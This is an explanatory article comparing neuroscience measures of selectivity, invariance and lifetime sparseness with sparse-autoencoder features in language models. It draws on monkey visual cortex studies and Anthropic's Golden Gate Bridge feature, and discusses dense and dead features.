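# Neuroscience measures of selectivity and invariance, applied to features in language models

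## What selectivity and invariance mean for neurons and for language-model features

Neuroscientists use selectivity and invariance to describe what a neuron responds to. Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to some inputs and not others. Invariance, which many papers call tolerance, is the degree to which the neuron's response or preference persists when the form of the input changes but its content does not. A neuron that fires for faces but not for cups is selective. If it still fires when the face is smaller or off to one side, it is also tolerant.

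Researchers who study the inside of language models claim both selectivity and invariance for features, which are patterns of activity that they extract from a model and match with concepts. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement for the general public, described this feature as "a specific combination of neurons" that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge.

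The statement "this feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" contains four claims, and each needs its own test:

- The feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge.
- The feature fires whenever the Golden Gate Bridge is present.
- It does so whatever the form: in English or Greek, by name or by description, in text or in a picture.
- The model uses the feature, so that changing its activation changes the model's output in a way that has to do with the bridge.

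A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. A feature that fired only on the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" would be selective, but it would miss almost every mention of the bridge. One that fired on every word of every text would miss no mentions, but it would also fire on unrelated text. A feature could also track the bridge perfectly without any later part of the model using it.

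Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the concept is present when the feature fires and that the feature influences behaviour. It was harder to show that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its description and so not fire on text that fits the description well. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. The check used only a few sentences, all explicitly about the bridge, so it does not measure how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present.

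### What each field records

A biological neuron sends short electrical pulses, or spikes. The spikes are nearly uniform in size, so the information lies in their number and timing. In a typical experiment, a researcher places an electrode near a neuron, shows a picture and counts the spikes over a fraction of a second. The count varies between showings, so the researcher repeats the picture and averages the counts to get one number per stimulus.

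A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An artificial neuron is a unit in the model that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 outputs 0.67. A neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum and outputs zero, because the rule in this example, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. The numbers at one layer for one token are called that layer's activations. They form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

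A feature is a direction in that space. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few active directions from a large learned dictionary. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a large body of text and take the activations $x$ at one layer for each token.
2. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$ in the dictionary: $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$.
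3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to approximate the original: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$ small on average. The left-hand term is the error of the approximation. The other term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens.

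Templeton and colleagues did this at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature therefore has a value of zero on nearly every token. This value, one per token, takes the place of the spike count. A person or another language model labels the feature after reading the texts on which it is most active.

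### Hits, false alarms and precision

Suppose a researcher records whether a feature fires on each of 10,000 passages of text, 100 of which mention the bridge. The counts are invented.

| | Passage mentions the bridge | Passage does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 90 |
| Feature is silent | 10 | 9,810 |

The hit rate, or sensitivity, is how often the feature fires on passages with the concept (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false-alarm rate is how often it fires on passages without the concept (90 out of 9,900, or about 0.9%). Precision is the share of the feature's responses that fall on passages with the concept (90 out of 180, or 50%).

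Half of this feature's responses have nothing to do with the bridge, even though its false-alarm rate is below 1%, because the bridge is rare. If the researcher had tested 100 passages with the bridge and 100 without, the same two rates would have given a precision of about 99%. Neuroscientists choose their stimuli and often show each kind the same number of times. In ordinary text most concepts are rare, so precision measured on a balanced test set can greatly overstate a feature's precision in use.

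Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for what this table calls precision. (In medical statistics, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative.) They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (text irrelevant to the label) to 3 (text that the label fits cleanly). The bridge feature's strong activations received high grades, while some of its weak activations were on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

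The table also needs a rule for when a feature counts as firing, because activations vary in size. This rule is central to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. By Anthropic's own grading, the median piece of text on which the bridge feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge. The critic compared the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had a partial answer: the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and setting very weak ones to zero barely harms the SAE's approximation. One person who replied to the critique agreed that small activations matter less but pointed out that removing them still makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

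The data support the claim that the text is about the bridge when this feature fires strongly, but not that it is about the bridge whenever the feature's activation is above zero. Raising the activation cutoff can increase precision, but it can only lower the hit rate or leave it unchanged, so precision and hit rate mean little unless they are measured at the same cutoff.

### Two kinds of invariance

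A unit can be tolerant in its response or in its preferences. For example, a neuron might fire 40 times a second for a large face and 10 times for a large cup, but 20 times for a small face and 5 for a small cup. Its response to each object halves with size, but its preference for the face stays at four to one.

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared two stages of the brain's visual pathway, area V4 and the later inferior temporal cortex (IT). They tested selectivity by scrambling natural images in a controlled way. The two populations encoded the intact images about equally well, but scrambling affected IT much more, as expected if its neurons respond to conjunctions of visual elements that scrambling breaks up. They tested tolerance by measuring how well objects could be distinguished from each population's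 responses across changes in position, size and context, and IT did better. Part of this gain came from neurons whose responses changed less under these transformations, and the rest came from neurons that kept their rank order of preferred objects more consistently.

The same distinction applies to features. A bridge feature might be half as active on a Greek mention as on an English one, but still far more active than on any other Greek text. It would then pass a test of whether its preference is preserved across languages, even though its responses are too unequal to pass a test of equal response.

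*Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* reports that the IT neurons most selective for shape were also the most tolerant, so the two properties did not trade off. Tolerance here means keeping the same shape preferences across size, position and orientation. Whether SAE features follow the same pattern has to be measured, because nothing in how an SAE works guarantees it.

Any test of invariance also depends on first deciding what counts as content. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python code and on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in English prose. Not firing in prose is a failure of invariance if the concept is "typing error", but good selectivity if it is "error in code". The misspellings alone could not decide between these two readings. Templeton and colleagues settled on errors in code after finding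 that the feature also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs to functions.

### Whether the model uses the feature

All the measures so far concern what makes a feature fire. To test a feature's effects, Templeton and colleagues used steering, which means adding to or fixing a direction in the model's activations to change its output. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the feature's label from texts on which it fires and intervened on texts where it was inactive, so the procedure did not guarantee that the effect would match the label. The experiment is good evidence that the direction can change the model's output in this way, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does in normal use, because the activation was far above any level they had observed.

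A more recent method classifies features by the tokens they make the model more likely to produce, not by the text that activates them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classes a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most differ by only a few letters, as "http" and "https" do, if the model's internal representations of those tokens are similar, and if the feature's influence is concentrated on a few tokens instead of spread over the top hundred. None of the three scores has an apparent cutoff, but the researchers set a threshold for each so that they could count and compare such features across layers and models. The method favours features that promote variants of one word, so a feature that supports an intermediate step of reasoning could fail the test and still be important to the model's computation.

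### Single units, populations and superposition

The measures bear on an old dispute over whether single neurons stand for things. Barwich's history of the idea, *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional surgeon who removes the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to grandmothers. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counts Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers among the idea's defenders, and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga among its opponents. Quian Quiroga's position is notable because he helped to discover concept cells, which are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or thing across different pictures and, under the strict definition, also to its name.

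*A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* gives practical reasons for representing a face with a single neuron and for distributing the representation across many. If one neuron stands for one face, the rest of the brain can identify the face directly from that neuron's activity. But needing a separate cell for each object limits how many objects the brain can handle. A distributed code, in which each neuron helps represent many things, removes that limit but adds a step to read out the pattern.

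A single neuron's response can also be ambiguous. Most recording sites in V4 respond more to natural-looking texture than to noise, but *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that a change in contrast can cancel the difference, so one site's response is not enough to distinguish low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise. A simple decoder could distinguish them by combining many sites after the effect of contrast was removed.

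In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found single neurons tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and decisions. This mixed selectivity is mostly nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination is not simply the sum of the responses to its parts. Nonlinear mixing helps with tasks that depend on combinations. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, in first or second place, and must press a button only for A in first place or B in second. A downstream cell that adds up weighted signals from an "A" neuron and a "first" neuron cannot do this with any choice of weights, but it can if it also receives input from a neuron that fires only for A in first place. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* offers a rival account, in which training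 tunes these cells to what the task requires, leaving fewer and simpler patterns. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes both purely selective and mixed neurons in the same part of the monkey prefrontal cortex.

Artificial networks have the same difficulty. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* shows a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one concept monosemantic. Their leading explanation is superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can give each concept one of these almost perpendicular directions and so store more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts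 then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few of them occur together.

If mixed selectivity is itself a useful computation, separating the mixed signals loses something. SAEs are built on the assumption behind superposition, that mixing is a way of packing concepts together and the right set of directions should recover them separately. An SAE feature is spread over many neurons, as in a population code, but researchers read it like a single selective cell. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, ccli (2026), a neuroscientist who heard Anthropic's case at a 2026 conference, remarked on the likeness to grandmother cells.

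The features are not copies of neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The LessWrong critic replied that a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, since correlations in a simulation with random numbers stayed below 0.02. So the features have some relation to individual neurons, but inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed most of them.

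### Differences between recording a brain and reading a model

Researchers already apply methods from each field to the other. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argued that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses find what they are meant to, and should test them on artificial networks. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used SAE features to predict activity in the human language areas, and found that the features carrying the most general information predicted it best. Several differences between neurons and language-model features determine which measures can be used for both.

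Researchers have far better access to a language model than to a brain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can read every neuron on any number of inputs without recording noise, easily switch a unit off, and return later to exactly the same network. Inputs don't need to be presented repeatedly, and a run over billions of tokens can measure even a very low false-alarm rate. Other laboratories can examine the same unit if the model is public, which Claude 3 Sonnet was not. But among 34 million features, some will match almost any concept on a small test set by chance.

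Unlike a neuron, which exists whether or not anyone analyses it, a feature is an estimate. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% was not captured by any feature. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionary also varies with its width, its training text and the random seed. The LessWrong critic took 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for 7 among those published for the largest. The published lists were probably incomplete, so the real overlap may be higher. A feature may therefore fail a test because of a fault in the SAE rather than in the model.

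An experimenter can enlarge a picture by 10%, turn it by 15 degrees or halve its contrast, and plot the neuron's response at each step. Text has few natural scales like these, though numbers, dates and text length are exceptions. English and Greek, or a name and a description, are separate categories with no measured steps between them. For most concepts, a test of invariance in language has to compare such categories, and its result depends on which ones the tester thought to include.

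Finally, a feature's activation on a token depends on the text before it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for addition that fires on the function name "bar" when earlier lines of code define "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when they define it as multiplying them. It also fires when "bar" calls another function that adds. A neuroscientist can put a blank screen between pictures to limit the influence of one on the next, but showing a model "bar" by itself would remove the earlier code that this feature responds to. The stimulus in a test of a language-model feature therefore has to be the whole passage.

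## Lifetime sparseness in monkey visual cortex

A researcher has to name a concept before computing a hit rate or precision. Neuroscientists often record from a neuron without knowing what it prefers, and in that case they use lifetime sparseness, which measures how unevenly one unit's responses are spread across a set of stimuli. A neuron that responds strongly to a few pictures and barely to the rest has high lifetime sparseness, whatever those few pictures show. The calculation requires only a list of responses, so it can also be applied to the activations of an SAE feature, though the result is much less informative there.

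### Face neurons and 68 pictures

The monkey temporal visual cortex contains neurons that respond mainly to faces. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) asked whether a single such neuron represents an individual or many neurons do so together. They recorded from two macaques and selected neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the most effective face as to the most effective non-face. For 14 of these neurons, they obtained responses to all 68 pictures: 23 human and monkey faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes such as woodland and countryside. They showed each picture for half a second and measured the response as the neuron's mean firing rate over 500 milliseconds, starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

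They summarised each neuron's responses with a quantity from the theory of memory networks, which neuroscientists now call the Treves-Rolls measure:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to stimulus $i$ and $n$ is the number of stimuli. The numerator is the square of the mean response, and the denominator is the mean of the squared responses. If a neuron either fires at one fixed rate or stays silent, $a$ is the share of stimuli that make it fire, so a neuron that fires for a fifth of the stimuli has an $a$ of 0.2. For graded responses, $a$ is a smoothed version of that share. A low $a$ means high sparseness.

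Many later papers report a rescaled form that rises with selectivity, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* credits to Vinje and Gallant:

$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/n}$$

$S$ is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all stimuli and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one stimulus. The divisor lets $S$ reach 1, since $a$ cannot fall below $1/n$.

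Rolls and Tovee found a mean $a$ of 0.65, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.36, so the neurons were far from responding to only one face each. One cell had a background rate of 20 spikes a second. Faces raised this by 27 spikes a second on average, but two faces raised it much more than the others, and some lowered it. Rolls and Tovee also calculated how much information one cell's firing rate carries about which of 20 faces the monkey is looking at. The average was 0.39 bits, compared with only 0.07 bits for 20 non-face pictures. Identifying one face out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits, so the brain would need many of these neurons to do it.

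These numbers depend heavily on how one treats background firing. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's background rate from its responses and set negative results to zero, the mean $a$ fell from 0.65 to 0.33, so $S$ rose from 0.36 to about 0.68. They put more weight on the uncorrected figure because a neuron can also respond by dropping below its background rate, which the corrected figure discards, and because in network models the next cell receives the whole firing rate, not just the change from background.

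The correction can also make an unresponsive neuron look selective. The cell with the background rate of 20 hardly responded to the 45 non-face pictures, but the correction lowered its $a$ for them from 0.81 to 0.21, probably because only a few small positive values remained after the subtraction. Since $a$ depends on the relative sizes of the responses and not on their overall scale, small fluctuations then count as much as strong preferences would.

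### Effects of the baseline and the stimulus set

Invented numbers make both problems easier to see.

| Responses | Mean | Mean square | $a$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to one of 10 stimuli, 0 to the rest | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12 to one of 10 stimuli, 2 to the rest | 3 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 to five of 10 stimuli, 0 to the rest | 5 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 to five of 100 stimuli, 0 to the rest | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

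Adding a baseline of 2 to every response cuts $S$ from 1 to 0.56, although the unit still responds above its baseline to only one stimulus in ten. A unit with no baseline firing that responds to half the stimuli also has an $S$ of 0.56. $S$ alone therefore can't distinguish a narrow preference on top of background firing from a broad preference without it.

The bottom two rows could describe the same unit, responding to the same five stimuli, before and after the researcher adds 90 stimuli that it does not respond to. The addition raises $S$ from 0.56 to 0.96. The divisor $1 - 1/n$ does not correct for this, because it only fixes the top of the scale at 1. The recordings of Rolls and Tovee show the reverse effect. When only the 23 faces were counted, the mean $a$ rose to 0.82 and $S$ fell to about 0.19, because this set left out the scenes, to which these neurons mostly did not respond. A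 value of $S$ is therefore hard to interpret without the list of stimuli, and a short list also adds sampling error.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

Population sparseness uses the same formula as lifetime sparseness, but it measures how unevenly the responses to one stimulus are spread across a set of neurons, rather than how unevenly one neuron's responses are spread across a set of stimuli. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) write in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* that earlier studies had implicitly treated the two as interchangeable. They credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out why researchers should distinguish them.

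Lifetime and population sparseness can take opposite extreme values. If four neurons fire equally for picture A and for nothing else, each has a lifetime $S$ of 1, but the population $S$ for that picture is 0 because all four respond alike. If instead one neuron fires equally for every picture and the other three never fire, the population $S$ is 1 for every picture, but the active neuron's lifetime $S$ is 0.

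Lifetime and population sparseness are linked in one respect. If one records only whether a neuron fires, the average share of pictures that each neuron fires to equals the average share of neurons that fire to each picture, since both are the number of filled cells in the table divided by the total number of cells. But different arrangements of filled cells can give the same average, and with graded responses, how strongly each neuron responds matters too. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* computed both kinds of sparseness for 256 model neurons and 1,000 image fragments. It calls lifetime sparseness a poor measure of how a population encodes images, because the two kinds correlate surprisingly weakly in some coding schemes.

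Lehky and colleagues had enough data to compare population sparseness with the selectivity of single neurons in a real brain. They recorded the responses of 674 neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT) to the same 806 photographs. Instead of $S$, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the extremes of a distribution are. Population sparseness was higher than single-neuron selectivity, mainly because neurons differ in dynamic range. If one neuron can reach 100 spikes a second and its neighbours never pass 10, it will dominate the population's response to many photographs even if all the neurons are equally selective. Franco and colleagues had concluded from a smaller sample in 2007 that the two measures were identical in IT.

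*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* measured population sparseness directly in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake macaques by imaging many neurons at once. Only about 0.5% of the neurons reached half their maximum response to a given natural picture. Population and lifetime sparseness were comparable, and both were much higher than electrode recordings had suggested. The electrode method may explain some of the gap. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, advancing an electrode until a cell fires, misses neurons that have no background activity and respond to none of the pictures shown, though they expected such neurons to be few. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* still describes visual cortical neurons as distributed and not strongly sparse, so the disagreement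 about V1 continues.

### Equal sparseness in areas V4 and IT

Rust and DiCarlo's earlier comparison found that IT neurons are more sensitive than V4 neurons to conjunctions of visual elements, and more tolerant of changes in position and size. *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* (DiCarlo and Rust, 2012) found that average sparseness is nonetheless closely matched in the two areas. A typical neuron in either area gave more than half its peak response to about 10% of natural images.

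The explanation is that selectivity for conjunctions raises sparseness, while tolerance lowers it. Suppose a curved edge appears at one particular spot in 10% of images. A neuron that responds only to the edge at that spot then responds to 10% of images. A particular combination of edges might appear at any given spot in only 1% of images, but somewhere in 10% of them. A neuron that responds to the combination anywhere also responds to 10% of images. It is more selective for features and more tolerant of position than the first neuron, but equally sparse.

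DiCarlo and Rust's data fit this account. Within each area, sparser neurons tended to be more selective for conjunctions and less tolerant. So if one unit has a higher $S$ than another, it may require a more specific combination of features, or it may fail to respond when the same thing appears elsewhere. Sparseness measures only how much of the stimulus set drives the unit, so a researcher needs separate tests to distinguish these explanations.

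### Are selective neurons less tolerant?

Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, measured sparseness and tolerance in the same 94 IT neurons. Across 213 pictures, mostly of isolated objects, $S$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.40. To measure tolerance, they chose an object that drove each neuron strongly, then changed the object's size, position or contrast, or placed another object beside it. They measured how much of the response remained. Size tolerance, for example, was the average response at the less effective sizes divided by the response at the best size. They used separate presentations to measure sparseness and tolerance, so that shared noise could not create a correlation between the two.

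More selective neurons were less tolerant on all four tests, with correlations between selectivity and tolerance ranging from −0.3 to −0.46. On average, neurons in the least selective third of the selectivity range responded over an area of the visual field more than twice as wide as those in the most selective third.

Zhivago and Arun reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*. They showed 99 IT neurons eight silhouettes, including a camel, a lamp and a jeep, each at four sizes, four positions and four orientations, and calculated tolerance in two ways:

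- Absolute tolerance is $1 - (R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(R_{\max} + R_{\min})$, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the neuron's highest and lowest responses to one shape across, say, the four sizes. It is 1 if the response does not change at all.
- Relative tolerance is the correlation between the neuron's responses to the eight shapes at one size and its responses to them at another, averaged over all pairs of sizes. It is 1 if the pattern of preferences stays the same.

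| Correlation with sparseness | Size | Position | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute tolerance | −0.81 | −0.77 | −0.85 |
| Relative tolerance | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The absolute measure reproduces the trade-off that Zoccolan and colleagues found, and the relative measure reverses it. Two invented neurons show how both results can hold. A narrow neuron fires 40 times a second for a large face and 4 for a large cup, but 10 for a small face and 1 for a small cup. Its absolute tolerance is 0.4, yet it responds ten times as strongly to the face as to the cup at both sizes. A broad neuron fires 40 times a second for a large face and 38 for a large cup, but 37 for a small face and 39 for a small cup. Its absolute tolerance is above 0.95, yet it responds more to the face when the objects are large and more to the cup when they are small.

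Zhivago and Arun interpret the trade-off as part of a more general pattern, in which a sharply tuned neuron is sharply tuned along every dimension, including size and position. Zoccolan and colleagues had also briefly tested whether each neuron's preference between one effective and one ineffective object survived changes in size, position and contrast. In highly selective neurons, changes in size never reversed the preference. Changes in position reversed it in 15% of cases (compared with 7% for weakly selective neurons), and changes in contrast reversed it in 23% (compared with 14%). The reversals were small, and Zoccolan and colleagues attributed them to noise between two nearly equal responses, for instance at the edge of the area where the neuron responds.

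Background firing lowers $S$ and raises absolute tolerance, so a group of neurons that differed only in background rate would show a trade-off between selectivity and tolerance. For example, adding 20 to every response raises the narrow neuron's absolute tolerance for the face from 0.4 to 0.67. Subtracting the baseline weakened Zhivago and Arun's correlation for size from −0.81 to −0.46, but it remained significant. Zoccolan and colleagues got nearly the same correlations with or without the subtraction.

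Relative tolerance favours selective neurons, because large differences between shapes stand out better from noise. Zhivago and Arun corrected for this by dividing each neuron's relative tolerance by the consistency of its responses across repeated trials. The correlation for size fell from 0.55 to 0.31 but was still significant. The trade-off and its reversal both remain after their controls, but are weaker.

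Neither formula works well for SAE features, which are silent most of the time. Absolute tolerance is zero whenever $R_{\min}$ is zero, so a feature that fires on a name in nine scripts out of ten scores the same as one that fires in a single script. If a feature fires on only one of eight concepts, its relative tolerance between two forms is exactly 1 as long as it fires on that concept in both, however weakly. If it is silent on every concept in one of the forms, the correlation is undefined. Relative tolerance is useful only for features that respond to several of the tested concepts to different degrees.

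### Sparseness as firing density

When researchers apply lifetime sparseness to an SAE feature, the stimuli are tokens, each with the text before it. Let $p$ be the feature's firing density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. Let $m_1$ be the mean of its activation on those tokens and $m_2$ the mean of the squared activation on them. All other tokens contribute exactly zero, so the mean over all tokens is $p\,m_1$ and the mean square is $p\,m_2$. Putting these into the Treves-Rolls formula gives

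$$a = \frac{(p\,m_1)^2}{p\,m_2} = p\,\frac{m_1^2}{m_2}$$

The fraction $m_1^2/m_2$ depends only on how much the active values vary. It is 1 if they are all equal and 0.5 if they follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. It cannot exceed 1, so $a$ is at most $p$. With millions of tokens, the divisor $1 - 1/n$ is practically 1, so $S$ is approximately $1 - a$.

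| Firing density | $S$ if active values are equal | $S$ if they are exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

A feature that fires on half of all tokens thus has a higher $S$ than the average IT neuron in the sample of Zoccolan and colleagues, and one that fires on 1% of tokens has a higher $S$ than their most selective neuron. This doesn't show that features are more selective than neurons, because neurons have background firing and noise. Experimenters also choose pictures that have some chance of driving a neuron, whereas most tokens in ordinary text are unrelated to any given feature.

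High sparseness also results partly from the training. Researchers describe an SAE by its $L_0$, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as the mean number of active features per token. As in the neuron table, counting the filled cells by row or by column gives the same total, so the mean firing density of the features is $L_0$ divided by the number of features in the SAE. The paper chose SAEs with an $L_0$ close to 100 for its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, this would give a mean density of about 0.6%.

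A TopK SAE fixes the average density of its features by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) used one with $k$ = 32 and a width of 4,096, and measured an average density of 0.0078, which is 32/4,096. Its features therefore have an average $S$ of at least 0.992. A TopK SAE with random weights would have the same average density, provided at least 32 features had positive values on each token, so the low density is not evidence that the features match concepts.

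A more basic limitation of $S$, for neurons as well as features, is that it depends only on the response values and not on which stimuli produced them. Moving a feature's activations to randomly chosen tokens would leave $S$ unchanged. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. Its $S$ is at least 0.9999. A feature that fired only on Los Angeles, at the same density and with the same distribution of values, would have an identical score. A feature that cleanly picked out past-tense verbs might fire on 3% of tokens and score lower than the mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles.

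If a feature fails to fire on half the mentions of its concept, its density halves, which also raises $S$. The loss of sensitivity that comes with wider SAEs would therefore look like a gain in selectivity.

A researcher could copy the design of the monkey experiments by choosing 100 concepts, collecting the same number of passages about each, and computing $S$ over the feature's mean activation for each concept. This removes the effect of how common the concepts are in ordinary text, but $S$ still barely separates the cases that matter. A feature that responds to only one concept in the set scores 1, and a feature that responds equally to two unrelated concepts scores 0.99. The researcher would learn more from looking at which concepts activate the feature most.

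The fraction $m_1^2/m_2$ in the formula does add information beyond firing density. It shows whether a feature has similar values whenever it is on, or many weak activations and a few strong ones. In the second case, the choice of cutoff will affect the feature's precision and hit rate more, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### Finding dense and dead features

Firing density takes little compute to measure. Plotting it on a logarithmic scale quickly shows which features fire too often or too rarely to be what their labels suggest, but someone still has to inspect those features.

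Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and found that the density comes from the model's own activations rather than from a fault in SAE training. They removed the dense features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again.

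Many dense features have an identifiable role. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others track its part of speech. Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features, and each may fire on a large share of tokens.

One dense feature near the end of the model is active on 16% of tokens, so it would rank among the least selective features in the dictionary by lifetime sparseness. But its effect on the output is very specific, since 98% of the 100 tokens whose probability it affects most begin with the letter R.

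Other dense features do lack a fixed meaning, so a single label for one would be wrong most of the time. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that seemed to track whichever topics the current text covered. One pair switched between facts about casinos and a search for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along these directions and asked a language model to judge which member of the pair the new text resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when its examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from elsewhere.

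Dense features deserve attention because they account for a large share of the total activation. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, with 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The features with the largest average shares were also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Lowering $L_0$ tended to concentrate activation further, and did so in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Pressure towards sparsity may therefore suppress minor features without making the major ones purer.

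Dead features, at the other extreme, never fire, so the formula divides zero by zero and their sparseness is undefined. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens has an $S$ of exactly 1, the highest possible score, but is almost useless.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many dead features to the starting conditions of training. Suppose one dimension of a model's activations is close to 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose initial weight on that dimension is 0.01 receives about +10 from it on every input and always fires, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 receives about −10 and never fires. A TopK SAE can then select the same $k$ features on every token. With $k$ = 64 and a width of 8,192, the share of dead features approaches 99.2% in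 the extreme case.

That SAE would have a mean density of 64/8,192, or 0.0078, and its population sparseness would look normal on every token, even though its 64 surviving features fired on everything. The text-to-speech SAE has the same mean density but had no dead features by its own million-token test. A researcher has to look at the distribution of densities, not only the mean, to detect the problem.

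Subtracting the average activation before training removes this cause. In AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this subtraction cut the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The problem was worst in models of proteins and images. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead features for every language model they tried.

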